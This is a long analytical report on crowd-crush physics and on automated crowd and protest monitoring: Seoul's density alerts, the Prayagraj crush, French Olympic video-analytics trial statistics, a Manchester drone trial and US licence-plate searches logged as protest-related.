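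The video showed two abrupt changes. At about 11:53, smooth walking changed to waves of stopping and starting, just as the outflow dropped below 0.8 people per metre of width per second. At about 12:19, the movement became irregular, and the crowd pushed people in all directions regardless of where they were trying to go. Helbing and colleagues called this crowd turbulence. Some people stumbled, those behind could not stop, and those who fell became obstacles for others. The accident began about ten minutes after the turbulence did.

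They proposed to measure the danger by a quantity they called pressure,

*P* = *ρ* × Var(**V**),

the density multiplied by the variance of the local velocities. This is different from the mechanical pressure on someone's chest, though Helbing and colleagues expected the two to rise together. Turbulence began when *P* passed 0.02 per second squared. With six people per square metre, that corresponds to local velocities spread around their average by only about 6 centimetres per second. Someone watching live screens could easily miss that, and Helbing and colleagues considered live viewing poorly suited to spotting critical conditions. They found the stop-and-go waves by playing the recording at ten times normal speed.

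Density alone would have been a less precise guide. Local densities can reach about twice the average, so a wide area measured by camera at five people per square metre may contain pockets of ten. The pressure threshold also depends on the size of the patch over which the software averages, so an operator cannot simply copy the figure from Mina into another system.

Helbing and colleagues found the thresholds by looking back at one disaster, which is weak evidence for how often an alarm based on them would be right. The year before the disaster, pressure at the same location stayed lower and no accident occurred, which gives the thresholds some support. The physical account also fits other disasters better than the usual talk of stampedes. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) points out that words such as "mass panic" tend to blame the victims, when people may fall simply because the bodies pressed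 around them are moving. According to *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012), turbulence at the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg was visible around a pole at 16:34 and by 16:53 had spread across almost the full width of the ramp where the disaster happened.

### Turbulence or a slow orbit?

Field measurements of very dense crowds are rare because researchers cannot safely create such crowds. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The event packs more than 5,000 people into the same square at the same hour every year.

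The average density rose steadily to nearly six people per square metre, with local peaks of nine. About half an hour before the opening, as the average passed 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, groups of hundreds began to move together along roughly circular paths, without any signal to coordinate them. Each orbit took about 18 seconds, with some groups turning clockwise and others anticlockwise. The people in one such group can have a combined weight of more than 10 tonnes, which explains why nobody inside it can resist the motion.

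Gu and colleagues explain the orbits with a mechanical model that combines friction with the ground and confinement by the surrounding walls, and needs no assumptions about how individuals behave. As evidence for the role of confinement, they note that when security staff split the crowd in two after the opening, both halves kept oscillating but at a higher frequency. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) gets similar orbits, lasting about 12 seconds, from a different mechanism, in which simulated people lose their balance faster than they regain it and their legs move to catch up with their bodies. Since both mechanisms produce the same kind of pattern, the pattern alone is not enough to tell which is right.

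Researchers also disagree about the earlier disasters. Gu and colleagues reanalysed video from the Love Parade in Duisburg, where density had reached about eight people per square metre, and found the same orbits. They conclude that crowd quakes are periodic rather than turbulent. This is persuasive for Duisburg, but they did not reanalyse Mina, where pilgrims were trying to move forward through a fairly open area and the motion may have been different. The 2025 review *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* describes stop-and-go waves and movement in several directions at Mina, and large orbits at Pamplona.

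A warning system can look for periodic motion in raw video without detecting or tracking anyone, and can measure it while people are still moving by less than the width of a body. The frequency is the same whether the software measures distance in pixels or metres, so the calibration errors that distort density estimates at the far end of a square should matter much less.

But Gu and colleagues chose to study the Pamplona crowds because they could do so safely. An alarm set to detect the transition to oscillation would have sounded there each year without a disaster following. Such an alarm may rarely predict deaths, even if it correctly detects that people have lost control of their own movement. An unnecessary warning at a festival might mean opening a gate for a while, but at a demonstration it could give police a reason to clear the square, so the rate of unnecessary warnings matters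 more there. In *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable*, Gu and Guiselin say their findings could in future inspire tools for detecting and preventing accidents.

### Seoul after Itaewon

On 29 October 2022, 159 people died in a narrow alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. The South China Morning Post reports that the authorities did not respond to early calls for help. People in the crowd had therefore raised the alarm before any crowd-monitoring software did.

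Seoul has since changed its monitoring and its response. *이태원 참사 4년…서울시·자치구 대응 어떻게 달라졌나* (Choi, 2026) describes how the city and its districts wrote into local ordinances safety procedures for events without an organiser, such as Halloween gatherings in Itaewon.

Seoul now has 1,094 crowd-sensing cameras, according to Kim Han-bin (2026) in *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리*. For Halloween 2026, the city concentrated on 361 of them in 14 busy areas. When density reaches five to six people per square metre, the system automatically alerts the control rooms of the city, district, police and fire service. The city also estimates how many people are in an area from mobile-phone signals and uses drones to look for bottlenecks in alleys.

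An alarm at five to six people per square metre would have come late in Pamplona, where the crowd began to oscillate at about four. Seoul also has earlier stages. Around Gangnam Station, public screens turn yellow at three to four people per square metre and red at five, when loudspeakers also start telling people to disperse, according to The Asia Business Daily. In Itaewon, the local district ties each level of crowding to an action. Staff ask people to keep right at the "caution" stage and separate the station's entrances from its exits at the "congestion" stage, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yongsan District Implements Four-Stage Crowd Management for a Safe Halloween in Itaewon*. This design is sensible because nobody has to work out what to do after the alert arrives.

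The results so far look good, but it is unclear how much the cameras contributed. In 2023, about 50,000 people filled the Hongdae club district late at night, roughly twice the usual number, and no significant accidents occurred. The headline of The Asia Business Daily's *Halloween Late Night 50,000 Gathered in Hongdae* credits AI crowd management, but the authorities had also deployed 1,710 personnel.

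The 2026 crowds were larger. The Korea Times' *Up to 125,000 gather in Seoul's Hongdae area on Halloween* (2026) gives city estimates of up to 125,000 people in Hongdae and about 30,000 in Itaewon. Kim Hyo-jin's *'핼러윈' 홍대 12만·이태원 2만 인파⋯경찰 7800명 투입* (2026) reports that earlier that evening, people in Hongdae were walking in one direction between fences in a fairly orderly way. Seoul had planned for 3,271 safety staff, 1,620 of them in Itaewon, and had closed Itaewon's main road to vehicles. Trains could skip crowded stations. Any of these measures might have prevented a crush without automatic alerts.

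Crushes are also too rare for a few years without one to settle the question. Even four consecutive Halloweens without a crush would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual risk as high as 53%. A more informative test would compare the alerts with densities that people had counted by hand from the same video, then measure how long officers took to respond and how quickly the density fell. The city's announcement lists equipment and staff, which is not enough information for this test.

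The response also includes ordinary policing. The Korea Times' *Police to deploy 7,800 personnel nationwide for crowd safety during Halloween* (2026) reports that officers would restrict entry if density became dangerous, and would also stop and search people for replica guns and illegal police costumes. Restricting entry can save lives in an alley, but at a protest it also determines who can take part.

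### Alerts and a crush at Prayagraj

The Maha Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival on the rivers at Prayagraj in northern India, was a much harder test. Organisers expected at least 400 million visits over six weeks in early 2025. Before dawn on 29 January, a crush killed at least 30 people and injured more than 90, according to The Tribune. Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025) reported nearly 40 deaths.

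AI crowd monitoring was already running at the site, which had about 2,750 cameras. About 250 of them used AI according to The Tribune, or more than 300 according to DW. Even the higher figure is only about one AI camera for every 13 hectares of the 4,000-hectare site, though officials presumably concentrated them at busy points. The system measured density at the bathing steps, the number of people entering per minute and the build-up at main junctions. Before the crush, an official named Kumar told Eastern Eye that staff tracked flow and density at the entrances, added up the results and interpolated from there. The control room could therefore have had a good estimate of the total crowd but a poorer one of the density at a spot between cameras.

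A senior administrative official told Context anonymously that the cameras had sent timely alerts about surges from every junction, but that there were too few police to stop a jam forming where the crush happened. A police official added that while officers rushed there, a second crush began across the river, where few officers were available. NPR (2025) reports that about 50,000 security personnel were in the city, so the problem may have been where they were posted rather than how many there were.

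If the anonymous official is right, the prediction in Prayagraj worked but the response failed, much as the response to callers failed in Itaewon. However, officials who had promoted a "digital" festival had a reason to defend the technology. Surge alerts from most junctions on one of the busiest nights of the festival would also have been of limited help, because the control room still had to work out which junction was about to become deadly. The official's account does not include the times of the alerts or the densities that triggered them.

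The Hajj is a more encouraging precedent, mainly because the authorities changed the site as well as monitoring it. After the 2006 disaster, Saudi organisers introduced automatic counting from surveillance cameras. They also made the streets one-way, scheduled groups of pilgrims, expanded the stoning sites' capacity and redesigned the plaza so that crowds could not build up there. Helbing and colleagues, who had advised on the changes, report that the next pilgrimage passed safely with significantly more people. Because all the changes were made together, the cameras' contribution is unknown, but the one-way streets would have reduced the danger without them.

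Amit Kumar, the senior police officer who ran the control centre at Prayagraj, told Context that after the festival his team would see where the AI had been right and wrong. Comparing a timed log of the alerts from junctions near the river with the movements of police units that night would show whether the warning or the police response came too late.

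## How often are alerts about unusual movement right?

The official who defended the cameras at Prayagraj did not say how many of their surge alerts were right. Figures are available for a trial on about 800 French cameras around the 2024 Olympics. Nearly nine in ten of its alerts about overcrowding were correct, compared with a fifth to a third of those about abandoned objects. Few of the correct alerts gave anyone a reason to act. Police at a demonstration would probably want to know about sudden crowd movements, but the operators set the software to raise almost no alerts about them, so how well it recognises them is still unknown.

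### Fixed rules and learned normality

With a fixed rule, a person decides in advance what deserves an alert. To watch for overcrowding, an operator draws a zone on the camera picture and picks two thresholds. The software counts the people in the zone and raises an alert if

*n* > *n*₀ and *n*/*A* > *ρ*₀,

where *n* is the number of people and *A* is the area of the zone in square metres. The condition on *n* stops three friends under an umbrella from counting as a dense crowd. According to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of the French trial, operators often chose settings such as more than 10 people at more than five per square metre.

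For a wrong-way rule, the operator marks the permitted direction as an arrow **d**. The software raises an alert if a person's velocity **v** points against the arrow, meaning **v** · **d** < 0. At one Olympic site, a single step in the wrong direction could trigger an alert.

In these systems, neural networks detect people and a rule defines what counts as an event, so an operator can often work out why an alert went off. But a rule catches only events that someone thought to list. The zone is also hard to draw, because in a flat picture a passenger standing safely on a platform may appear to have their head and torso over the tracks, and the software then reports a person on the line.

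Other systems learn what is normal from footage. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict each video frame from the frames before it. In simplified form, the anomaly score is the difference between the actual frame *I* and the predicted frame *Î*:

*s*ₜ = |*I*ₜ − *Î*ₜ|².

A network trained only on ordinary footage of a footpath predicts pedestrians well and a passing cyclist badly, so the cyclist gets a high anomaly score. Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) also used footage of crimes. They labelled whole videos as containing a crime or not, so nobody had to mark the exact moment of each crime. They then cut each video into 32 segments and trained a network to score the highest-scoring segment of a crime video above the highest-scoring segment of an ordinary one.

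Learned models can flag events that nobody specified in advance, including a lawful march on a road that usually carries traffic. They produce a score that doesn't show what was unusual, and someone has to choose how high the score must be to trigger an alert.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Researchers often compare learned models on two collections of video. ShanghaiTech has 437 clips from 13 scenes on a university campus. Its 130 abnormal events include people cycling or skateboarding on walkways, chasing each other and fighting. UCF-Crime has 1,900 surveillance videos, totalling about 128 hours, and covers 13 kinds of event, such as robbery, fighting and vandalism. One of the 13 is arrest, so flagging police as they arrest someone counts as a correct detection. Neither collection has a category for demonstrations.

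The usual score is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen abnormal frame a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one:

AUC = P(*s*(abnormal) > *s*(normal)).

Random guessing would score 50%. Among methods that learn only from normal footage, the frame-prediction network scored 72.8% on ShanghaiTech in 2018, and MULDE scored 86.7% in 2024. RTFM (2021), which also trains on clips labelled abnormal, scored 97.2% on a different split of the same videos. On UCF-Crime, Sultani and colleagues' original method scored 75.4%, and VadCLIP had reached 88.0% by 2024.

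AUC measures how well a system ranks frames across all possible thresholds, but a control room has to pick one. Suppose the scores of normal and abnormal frames follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 88%, an operator who caught 90% of abnormal frames would also flag 35% of normal ones. If the operator flagged only 1% of normal frames, the system would catch about 25% of abnormal ones, compared with 83% for a system with an AUC of 99%.

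If software judged the footage from each of 300 cameras once every ten seconds, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce nearly 26,000 false alerts a day. The UCF-Crime benchmark hardly shows this base-rate problem because almost half its test videos contain a crime, a far higher share than in footage from any real street.

Tests closer to the intended use help only partly. Before the French trial, the national metrology laboratory tested five competing products on footage the interior ministry had made for the tests. The Comité d'évaluation found that results in real stations and streets generally differed from laboratory results. Camera distance, weather, lighting and street furniture all affected the results.

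### Eight listed events and four operators

The French trial used listed events rather than learned normality. The law allowed it only at sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, so no operator could test the software on a demonstration. Bouadi and Lelieur (2024), in *Algorithmic detection of ‘abnormal events’ during the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games*, give the eight events in English:

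- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the common direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movement
- excessive density of people
- fires

The operators in the trial were the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. Cannes used software from Videtics, and the others used software from Wintics. The suppliers had trained their software on labelled clips, such as clips of people falling, and it did not keep learning from the cameras. Between April and December 2024, the operators used it at 33 events and about 70 places. According to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), the trial cost around €0.9 million.

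To set the thresholds, staff first chose which events each camera should look for, drew the zones and entered the limits. They then ran the software on live images without acting on the alerts, and adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms. An interior ministry official had to be present throughout. RATP had ten days for this before the Olympics, and Cannes had four before its film festival.

Operators could make some adjustments only during the event. At the Roland-Garros tennis tournament, the police operator needed several attempts to find thresholds that made sense for police work. RATP also set a minimum gap of 30 seconds between repeated alerts for the same event on the same camera, keeping it short to avoid missing something important on a busy network.

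The thresholds therefore reflected both the danger and the number of alerts staff could handle. An alert set at five people per square metre, like Seoul's automatic alerts, would have come late in Pamplona. The density rule never triggered an alert at the Cannes festival, which the Comité d'évaluation attributes to the high thresholds operators chose.

### Correct alerts and useful alerts

The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet used to the system. Their figures come from the Paralympics a few weeks later. The table gives the main published counts, with precision in the last column.

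| Operator and period | Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Density | 359 | 42 | 90% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| RATP, Olympics | Density | 305 | 41 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Prohibited area | 1,222 | 324 | 79% |
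| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% |
| SNCF, six events | Prohibited area | 660 | 233 | 74% |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 206 | 423 | 33% |

Only 42 of the 401 density alerts the police received were false, and two organisations with different cameras found almost the same precision. Density also suits the software, because operators were looking for a common condition in places where they expected crowds. However, the police found that the software sometimes had difficulty counting tightly packed people because the cameras were mounted so high. Cameras too close to a crowd also caused problems, because they did not capture whole bodies. The software may therefore do worse in a crush than its average precision suggests.

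Correct alerts were seldom useful. Of the 431 alerts of all kinds that the police received during the Paralympics, 55 had some operational use and led the control room to act. The published figures don't show how many of the 55 concerned density. At RATP, 14 of 2,085 Olympic alerts mattered operationally. Only one of the 14 concerned density, although 305 density alerts were correct.

The gap arises partly from what the operators counted as correct. An alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks was correct, even though the worker was supposed to be there. SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects during the Olympics. Of these, 168 were false, mostly because the software misidentified station furniture, puddles or reflections as luggage. Another 81 were about cleaning equipment, and the operator counted these alerts as correct. Only 21 alerts, or 8%, were relevant.

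Each operator also used its own definitions, and the totals are sometimes inconsistent. SNCF reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct. But if the six events in the table include the Olympics, at most 78% of those alerts could have been correct, based on SNCF's own counts.

Very few alerts led to an intervention. The Paris police made one intervention because of the software, and SNCF made seven, six of them for people in prohibited areas. One alert led to a person who had been climbing under a locomotive on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. RATP reports 62 operational interventions based directly on alerts, but the Comité d'évaluation describes the same 62 as cases that staff passed to the security control room, a few of which led to an intervention.

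The evaluators attribute the low numbers largely to the exceptional security presence. Martineau and Peu (2025) report in *bilan des jeux olympiques et paralympiques dans le domaine de la sécurité* that 30,000 police and gendarmes and 10,000 soldiers were on duty each day of competition. Overcrowding also tends to occur at exits and ticket offices, where staff are already present. Police usually surround large demonstrations too, so density alerts may add little there unless they reveal something that officers on the spot cannot see. Officers could not see the small irregular movements that preceded the crush at Mina, but the French density rule did not measure such movements.

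The software was most useful in places where nobody was supposed to be. At the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, police used it to watch a large uninhabited area across the river. They could check an alert with a drone and send a cycle patrol. Even there, branches, animals and insects caused many false alerts.

### The Cannes film festival

During the Cannes festival, from 14 to 26 May 2024, the 17 cameras in the city's trial produced 37,194 alarms. One municipal officer worked each shift and received about two alarms a minute, day and night. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them and found none that required a colleague on the ground to intervene. They didn't get to the other 11,555, so the trial cannot show whether any of those mattered.

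Only the wrong-direction and prohibited-area rules worked. The people the software found in prohibited areas were the festival's own security guards. Officers also had to log the alarms by hand, and the town concluded that the officers would have been more useful elsewhere.

Later trials in Cannes went better. Staff chose lower cameras, the supplier adjusted the software, and a higher alert threshold reduced alarms to a number an officer could manage. Across all the Cannes events, officers went to check one alarm, for a weapon at the Christmas funfair. It was an unsharpened katana that someone had won at a stall. The weapon detector had improved since May, when it missed some of the guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. But raising the threshold can reduce false alarms even if detection hasn't improved, so without a count of missed events, no one can tell how much of the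 improvement came from better detection.

### Why nobody could judge crowd movement

RATP set its crowd-movement rule to react only to high speeds. It received no alerts during the Olympics and had received only one earlier, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF applied the rule to 100 camera views during the Olympics and received no alerts, and it recorded two movements in the whole trial. Cannes had none at its festival, and the Paris police had two during the Paralympics.

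The police prefecture and the government's Olympic delegation nevertheless listed crowd movement among the uses that had performed satisfactorily. Both of the police alerts were correct, but two out of two is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true precision as low as 22%. The Comité d'évaluation includes crowd movement in one list of satisfactory uses but describes the results as uncertain a few pages later, which is the conclusion its evidence supports.

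The operators used high thresholds because the software could mistake people leaving a concert, who walk quickly in the same direction, for a dangerous rush. SNCF found it difficult to define rapid gathering or dispersal in a way that separated the two. The same difficulty would arise at a demonstration, where a crowd may hurry because the march has restarted or because people are running from tear gas.

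Precision covers only the alerts that went off. To measure recall, someone has to find the events the software missed by watching the same footage independently. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample, but only some operators did them, and only occasionally. SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no incident that the software should have caught. None of the cameras set to measure density had a view of the overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024.

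The Paris police ran no tests of this kind on their own initiative. At the committee's request, they checked whether the software had missed any police patrols in the prohibited area at Vaires-sur-Marne. It had detected the only two, which is a small success, but two patrols on one day are too few to measure recall reliably.

Staged events would have provided more evidence. The committee wanted staff to leave bags, light fires and walk into prohibited areas to see whether the software detected these events. RATP wanted to simulate crowd movements and regretted that it had no direct access to the supplier to arrange this. Having volunteers run across an empty station concourse would have tested this rule better than eight months without alerts.

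### Who gets flagged by mistake

A false alert about a person can bring an officer to someone who has done nothing wrong, which is worse than wasting time on a false alert about a bucket. The abandoned-object detector sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for objects. In stations, it also mistook people sitting next to luggage for objects. The Comité d'évaluation considered these errors more serious than the detector's confusion with benches and bins.

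It found no case in which an operator had used the system to discriminate. RATP had chosen stations near events or where many lines met, and the software flagged all sorts of people in prohibited areas, starting with the operators' own staff. Still, an error of this kind can mainly affect homeless people without anyone intending it, because they spend more time sitting still in stations. Protesters at a sit-in also sit still, usually with their bags beside them.

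Other mistakes came from what people were doing or carrying. The weapon detector in Cannes reacted to outstretched arms, to people scratching their noses, and later to pushchairs and bag straps. The Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsman, warned that such systems might treat equipment that disabled people need as prohibited objects. The fall detector could not reliably tell people who had fallen from people who had chosen to lie down. In Cannes, it also mistook a pavement for a person on the ground.

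An officer was supposed to catch these errors, but the alert gave only the camera, the time and the type of event, and did not mark the part of the picture that had triggered it. RATP would have liked such a marker, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the whole image without being steered by the software. Leaving out the marker helps stop officers from simply agreeing with the software, but an officer who knows only that a busy picture contains a weapon may settle on the wrong person. The trial did not compare the two designs.

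### Liked by its users, unproven for parliament

Most of the people who worked with the software wanted to keep it. Five of SNCF's six video operators favoured further trials, and one said the false alerts did not bother him because he always understood what had caused them. Staff at RATP were similarly enthusiastic. Police views were more mixed. One officer told the evaluators during the Olympics that the software was perhaps the future, but not the present. Officers in Cannes found the first trial discouraging and the later ones promising.

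These opinions deserve some weight, because the users knew how much work the alerts caused. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so a tool that suggests where to look is appealing. RATP said it had learned of dangerous behaviour on its tracks that staff would otherwise have missed, and according to the evaluation, RATP halved its response time after an alert. But the trial had no comparison group of similar stations without the software, and the organisations that supplied the statistics were also asking to continue.

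Many users also wanted the software to do more. RATP staff suggested detecting fights and following individuals without biometric analysis, and one employee wanted help finding unlicensed street vendors. SNCF operators were interested in automatic real-time searches for people. Paris police officers regretted that the trial covered only exceptional events. They thought the software might be more useful in everyday work or in public-order policing, for example when a march suddenly changes direction. Detecting such a change would depend on crowd-movement detection, for which the trial had produced the least evidence.

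The Sénat concluded that the results were too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the system permanent or dropping it. Its rapporteurs argued that interventions were not the only measure of success, because an alert can help an operator even if checking the screen shows that no intervention is needed. That is reasonable, although the benefit depends on how often these checks reveal something the operator would have missed. The rapporteurs recommended a longer trial, which could include using the software outside major events in clearly defined high-risk areas, and wanted users to help define how performance is measured.

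Martineau and Peu, reporting to the National Assembly, also thought it was too early to judge the trial and supported extending it. They attributed the security of the Games mainly to the number of personnel on the ground. A longer trial in ordinary conditions would remove that complication, but it would still provide little information about missed events unless the operators staged events or checked a sample of footage by hand.

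### Willesden Green and Mannheim

Transport for London tested alerts for a more ambitious list of behaviours at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. Its *Smart Station end of PoC report* describes a system that analysed images from existing cameras and notified staff about customers' movement and behaviour. The system was originally meant to catch fare evaders, but the trial also covered crowd movements and criminal or antisocial behaviour.

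The software issued more than 44,000 alerts, according to Wired figures cited in Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*. Staff received 19,000 of them in real time, or roughly 50 a day at a single station. These figures show how much work the system created, but they don't measure its precision because they don't separate correct alerts from false ones.

Aggression proved difficult to detect. The Comité d'évaluation reports that passengers set off several alerts just by raising an arm. Such errors may be tolerable on a quiet platform, but less so at a rally, where people repeatedly wave, hold up placards and raise their fists. Police visited the station outside opening hours to show weapons to the cameras and train the software to recognise them. Much of the trial therefore served to develop the software rather than to test a finished product.

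In late 2018, the German city of Mannheim launched a pilot of software that looks for behaviour typical of crime and does not use face recognition. Hamburg began a three-month trial of the same approach in July 2023 on the Hansaplatz, a square near its main station. The French evaluators' international comparison describes both projects but gives no error rates. It cites conflicting accounts from Belgium. According to press reports, camera analysis saves police time there, but a human rights group says Brussels officers are overwhelmed by alarms, many of them false, and cannot respond to them all.

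## Where have states used these tools on crowds and protests?

French law kept the Olympic trial away from demonstrations, but police elsewhere have used related tools on them. In March 2025, Greater Manchester Police used software to analyse drone video of a protest. Over ten months, US agencies ran hundreds of number-plate searches connected with protests. A US federal agency also flew large drones over demonstrations in Los Angeles. The evidence from China mainly concerns products that offer alarms for protests, and it is unclear whether police have used them at any particular demonstration. There is no good evidence in any of these cases that software forecast where protesters would go.

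The quality of the evidence varies a lot. A log of searches is stronger evidence than a contract, which shows only that officers had the means to use a tool, not that they used it. A sales demonstration is weaker than either, because it may show something no customer has ever tried.

### A drone over Old Trafford

The Manchester trial of 9 March 2025 is a rare documented case of crowd analytics at a protest. Manchester United were playing Arsenal at Old Trafford, and a protest formed near the stadium before the match. *Using AI to improve public safety at public events* (Kirchmaier, 2025) describes how a drone filmed the stadium and the surrounding area and sent the video over an encrypted connection to servers at the London School of Economics (LSE). A platform called N-AI analysed it there and sent crowd data to Gold Command, the officers in overall charge of the operation, who saw people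 as dots on a map. They used the map to follow the protest while other fans were arriving.

N-AI processed more than two and a half hours of video. According to Kirchmaier, it helped commanders spot surges, bottlenecks and obstructions, including parked police vans. A view from above helps because officers beside a van may not notice that it has narrowed a crowd's way out. He also writes that the police made faster decisions as crowds merged during the protest, but he doesn't describe a decision that they would have made differently without the software.

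Kirchmaier led the project, so he had an interest in its success, and he gives no error rates. He reports "100 per cent system reliability", which seems to mean that the system kept running throughout the event. It could have done that and still miscounted the crowd. Chris Sykes, an assistant chief constable in Greater Manchester, said that the crowd estimates specialist officers used to make were reasonable but nowhere near as accurate as the software's. Testing that claim would require comparing both with a more reliable figure, such as a hand count of heads in a sample of frames, and Kirchmaier does not mention one.

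It is also unclear whether the software measured density. Kirchmaier says the commanders received density data in real time. But Sykes, whom he quotes in the same article, says the software reports how many people are in the crowd and will "soon" be able to report density and crushing. Both statements could be true if the map showed where people were bunching without converting this into people per square metre. The difference matters for safety because 5,000 people are comfortable in 5,000 square metres, but in 800 square metres they would be at more than six per square metre, the level above which the flow at Mina collapsed.

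The project's stated aim goes beyond what it did that day. LSE's *Could this tech save lives?* (2025), a short film about the work, presents it as an attempt to predict and prevent crowd crushes. A few weeks later, Kirchmaier wrote that ongoing work would soon allow the system to anticipate crowd behaviour from historical patterns and live data. He and Sykes attended a conference on AI in policing at London's City Hall in July 2026, but LSE's notice about the event, *Policing for London in the Age of AI* (2026), contains no new results from Manchester.

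The dots on the map do not identify anyone, but the software produced them from high-definition video of a protest. Kirchmaier describes the system as privacy-compliant but does not say who kept the video or for how long.

### Where Britain's new money is going

Britain has since committed far more money to police AI, but none of the announced priorities is a crowd tool. *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026), published in January on the official police website Science and Technology in Policing, announced a national centre that would make approved tools available to all 43 forces in England and Wales. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reports that the £115 million would cover three years and the number of live face-recognition vans would rise from 10 to 50.

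The centre, PoliceAI, launched on 10 June 2026. Science and Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) puts the centre's funding at £75 million over three years, as part of a £140 million Home Office investment that also pays for 40 more face-recognition units. It does not explain how these sums relate to the £115 million.

In its first year, the centre plans to help officers sort and summarise digital evidence, respond to crimes committed with AI, analyse video from street cameras, and transcribe emergency calls. The video tools are the most similar to movement analysis, but their stated purpose is to find leads and return stolen belongings, which means searching footage after a crime.

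Campaigners have objected to the spending. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* (2026) announced public meetings in London, Manchester and Bristol for that autumn and called for an end to "predictive" policing. It criticises crime prediction, risk scores and face recognition, but does not mention the drone trial at Old Trafford. A police force could expand crowd monitoring from drones without attracting much of this criticism, because the system does not identify individuals or predict who will commit a crime.

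### Plate searches marked "protest"

The best evidence that police have used movement data on protests comes from the search logs of Flock, a US company that sells license plate readers and a surveillance dashboard. EFF used public-records requests to obtain records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 federal, state and local agencies ran searches connected with protests.

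Flock's cameras photograph every passing car and store its plate, colour, make and model with the time and place. An officer can later search by plate or description, but has to enter a reason. Because agencies share their data, one police department's search can cover thousands of other camera networks. The following examples show what officers entered.

| Agency | Reason logged | Searches | Target | Networks searched |
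|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spokane County, Washington | "no kings" | 3 | A work van, bus or box truck | 95 |
| Beaumont, Texas | "KINGS DAY PROTEST" | 6 | Two vehicles | 1,774 |
| Tempe, Arizona | "ATL No Kings Protest" | 3 | Apparently any red vehicle in a certain period | 425 |
| Homewood, Alabama | "PROTEST CASE" and "PROTEST INV." | 4 | Three vehicles | 1,308 |
| Lubbock, Texas | "protest veh" | 2 | One Tennessee plate | 5,966 |

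"ATL" is police shorthand for "attempt to locate". In the Tempe search, officers do not seem to have been looking for a particular plate. A search for any red vehicle also returns the cars of uninvolved drivers, and an officer then has to decide which cars to examine more closely.

Police ran these searches, but the logs leave out a lot, and EFF doesn't report what most of the searches found or what officers did next. EFF accepts that some may have concerned crimes at protests, even where the officer didn't name one. Homewood's wording suggests an investigation of some kind. The Lubbock search coincided with a rally about the effects of immigration policy on mental health, and nothing in the logged reason indicates a crime.

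EFF wants cities to shut down these cameras, so it is not a neutral source. But it quotes the officers directly from the logs, and other reporting supports its account. *California Cops Investigate 'Immigration Protest' With AI-Camera System*, published by 404 Media, describes a separate search by a Californian police department. When Smalley (2025) reported EFF's findings in *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds*, a Flock spokesperson did not immediately respond to her request for comment.

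EFF counts 19 agencies that searched in connection with the No Kings protests but lists 20, and the list leaves out Spokane County, whose officers had typed "no kings" as their reason for searching. These errors do not affect the main finding.

It is difficult to say how common protest searches are. If there were fewer than 1,000, they made up less than 0.01% of the 12 million, but EFF could count only searches in which the officer had typed "protest" or something similar. About 20% of the searches it reviewed gave a vague reason such as "investigation" or "suspect". If that share holds for the whole dataset, about 2.4 million searches had vague reasons, and the logs don't show how many of those concerned protests. Flock has said it will require officers to select a specific crime, but an officer could still pick one that has little to do with the real reason for the search.

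Tulsa police logged at least 38 protest-related searches, covering a demonstration against deportation raids, one supporting the pro-Palestinian activist Mahmoud Khalil, and the June No Kings protest. Three agencies searched dozens of times for activists from Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group that uses civil disobedience against factory farms.

The California Highway Patrol ran dozens of those plate searches on 27 May 2025. The activists say the date matched an annual gathering whose participants typically leave early in the morning and drive across the state to an undisclosed protest site. Repeated searches during such a drive could show police which way the cars were heading. This is the closest example to forecasting in EFF's findings, but the software only shows where each car has been, so an officer would have to guess the destination.

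In one case with a known outcome, Border Patrol officers ran seven searches for the plate of a motorist who had raised a middle finger at vehicles carrying detainees, then allegedly pulled in front of one and slowed down, forcing it to brake hard. The officers gave "assault on agent" as the reason, and federal prosecutors charged the motorist in August 2025. These searches followed an alleged offence, which makes them easier to defend than a search with no reason except "protest".

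### How Flock teaches police to watch a march

Koebler reports that in a 2025 Flock webinar about protests, presenter Caity Peak asked viewers to imagine they were commanding the response to a No Kings protest, while a dashboard showed surveillance tools across Denver. The dashboard combined a response plan, traffic data, floor plans of nearby buildings, and feeds from street cameras and from cameras inside businesses and government buildings. The webinar is evidence of what Flock teaches, but it does not establish that Denver police used the dashboard this way.

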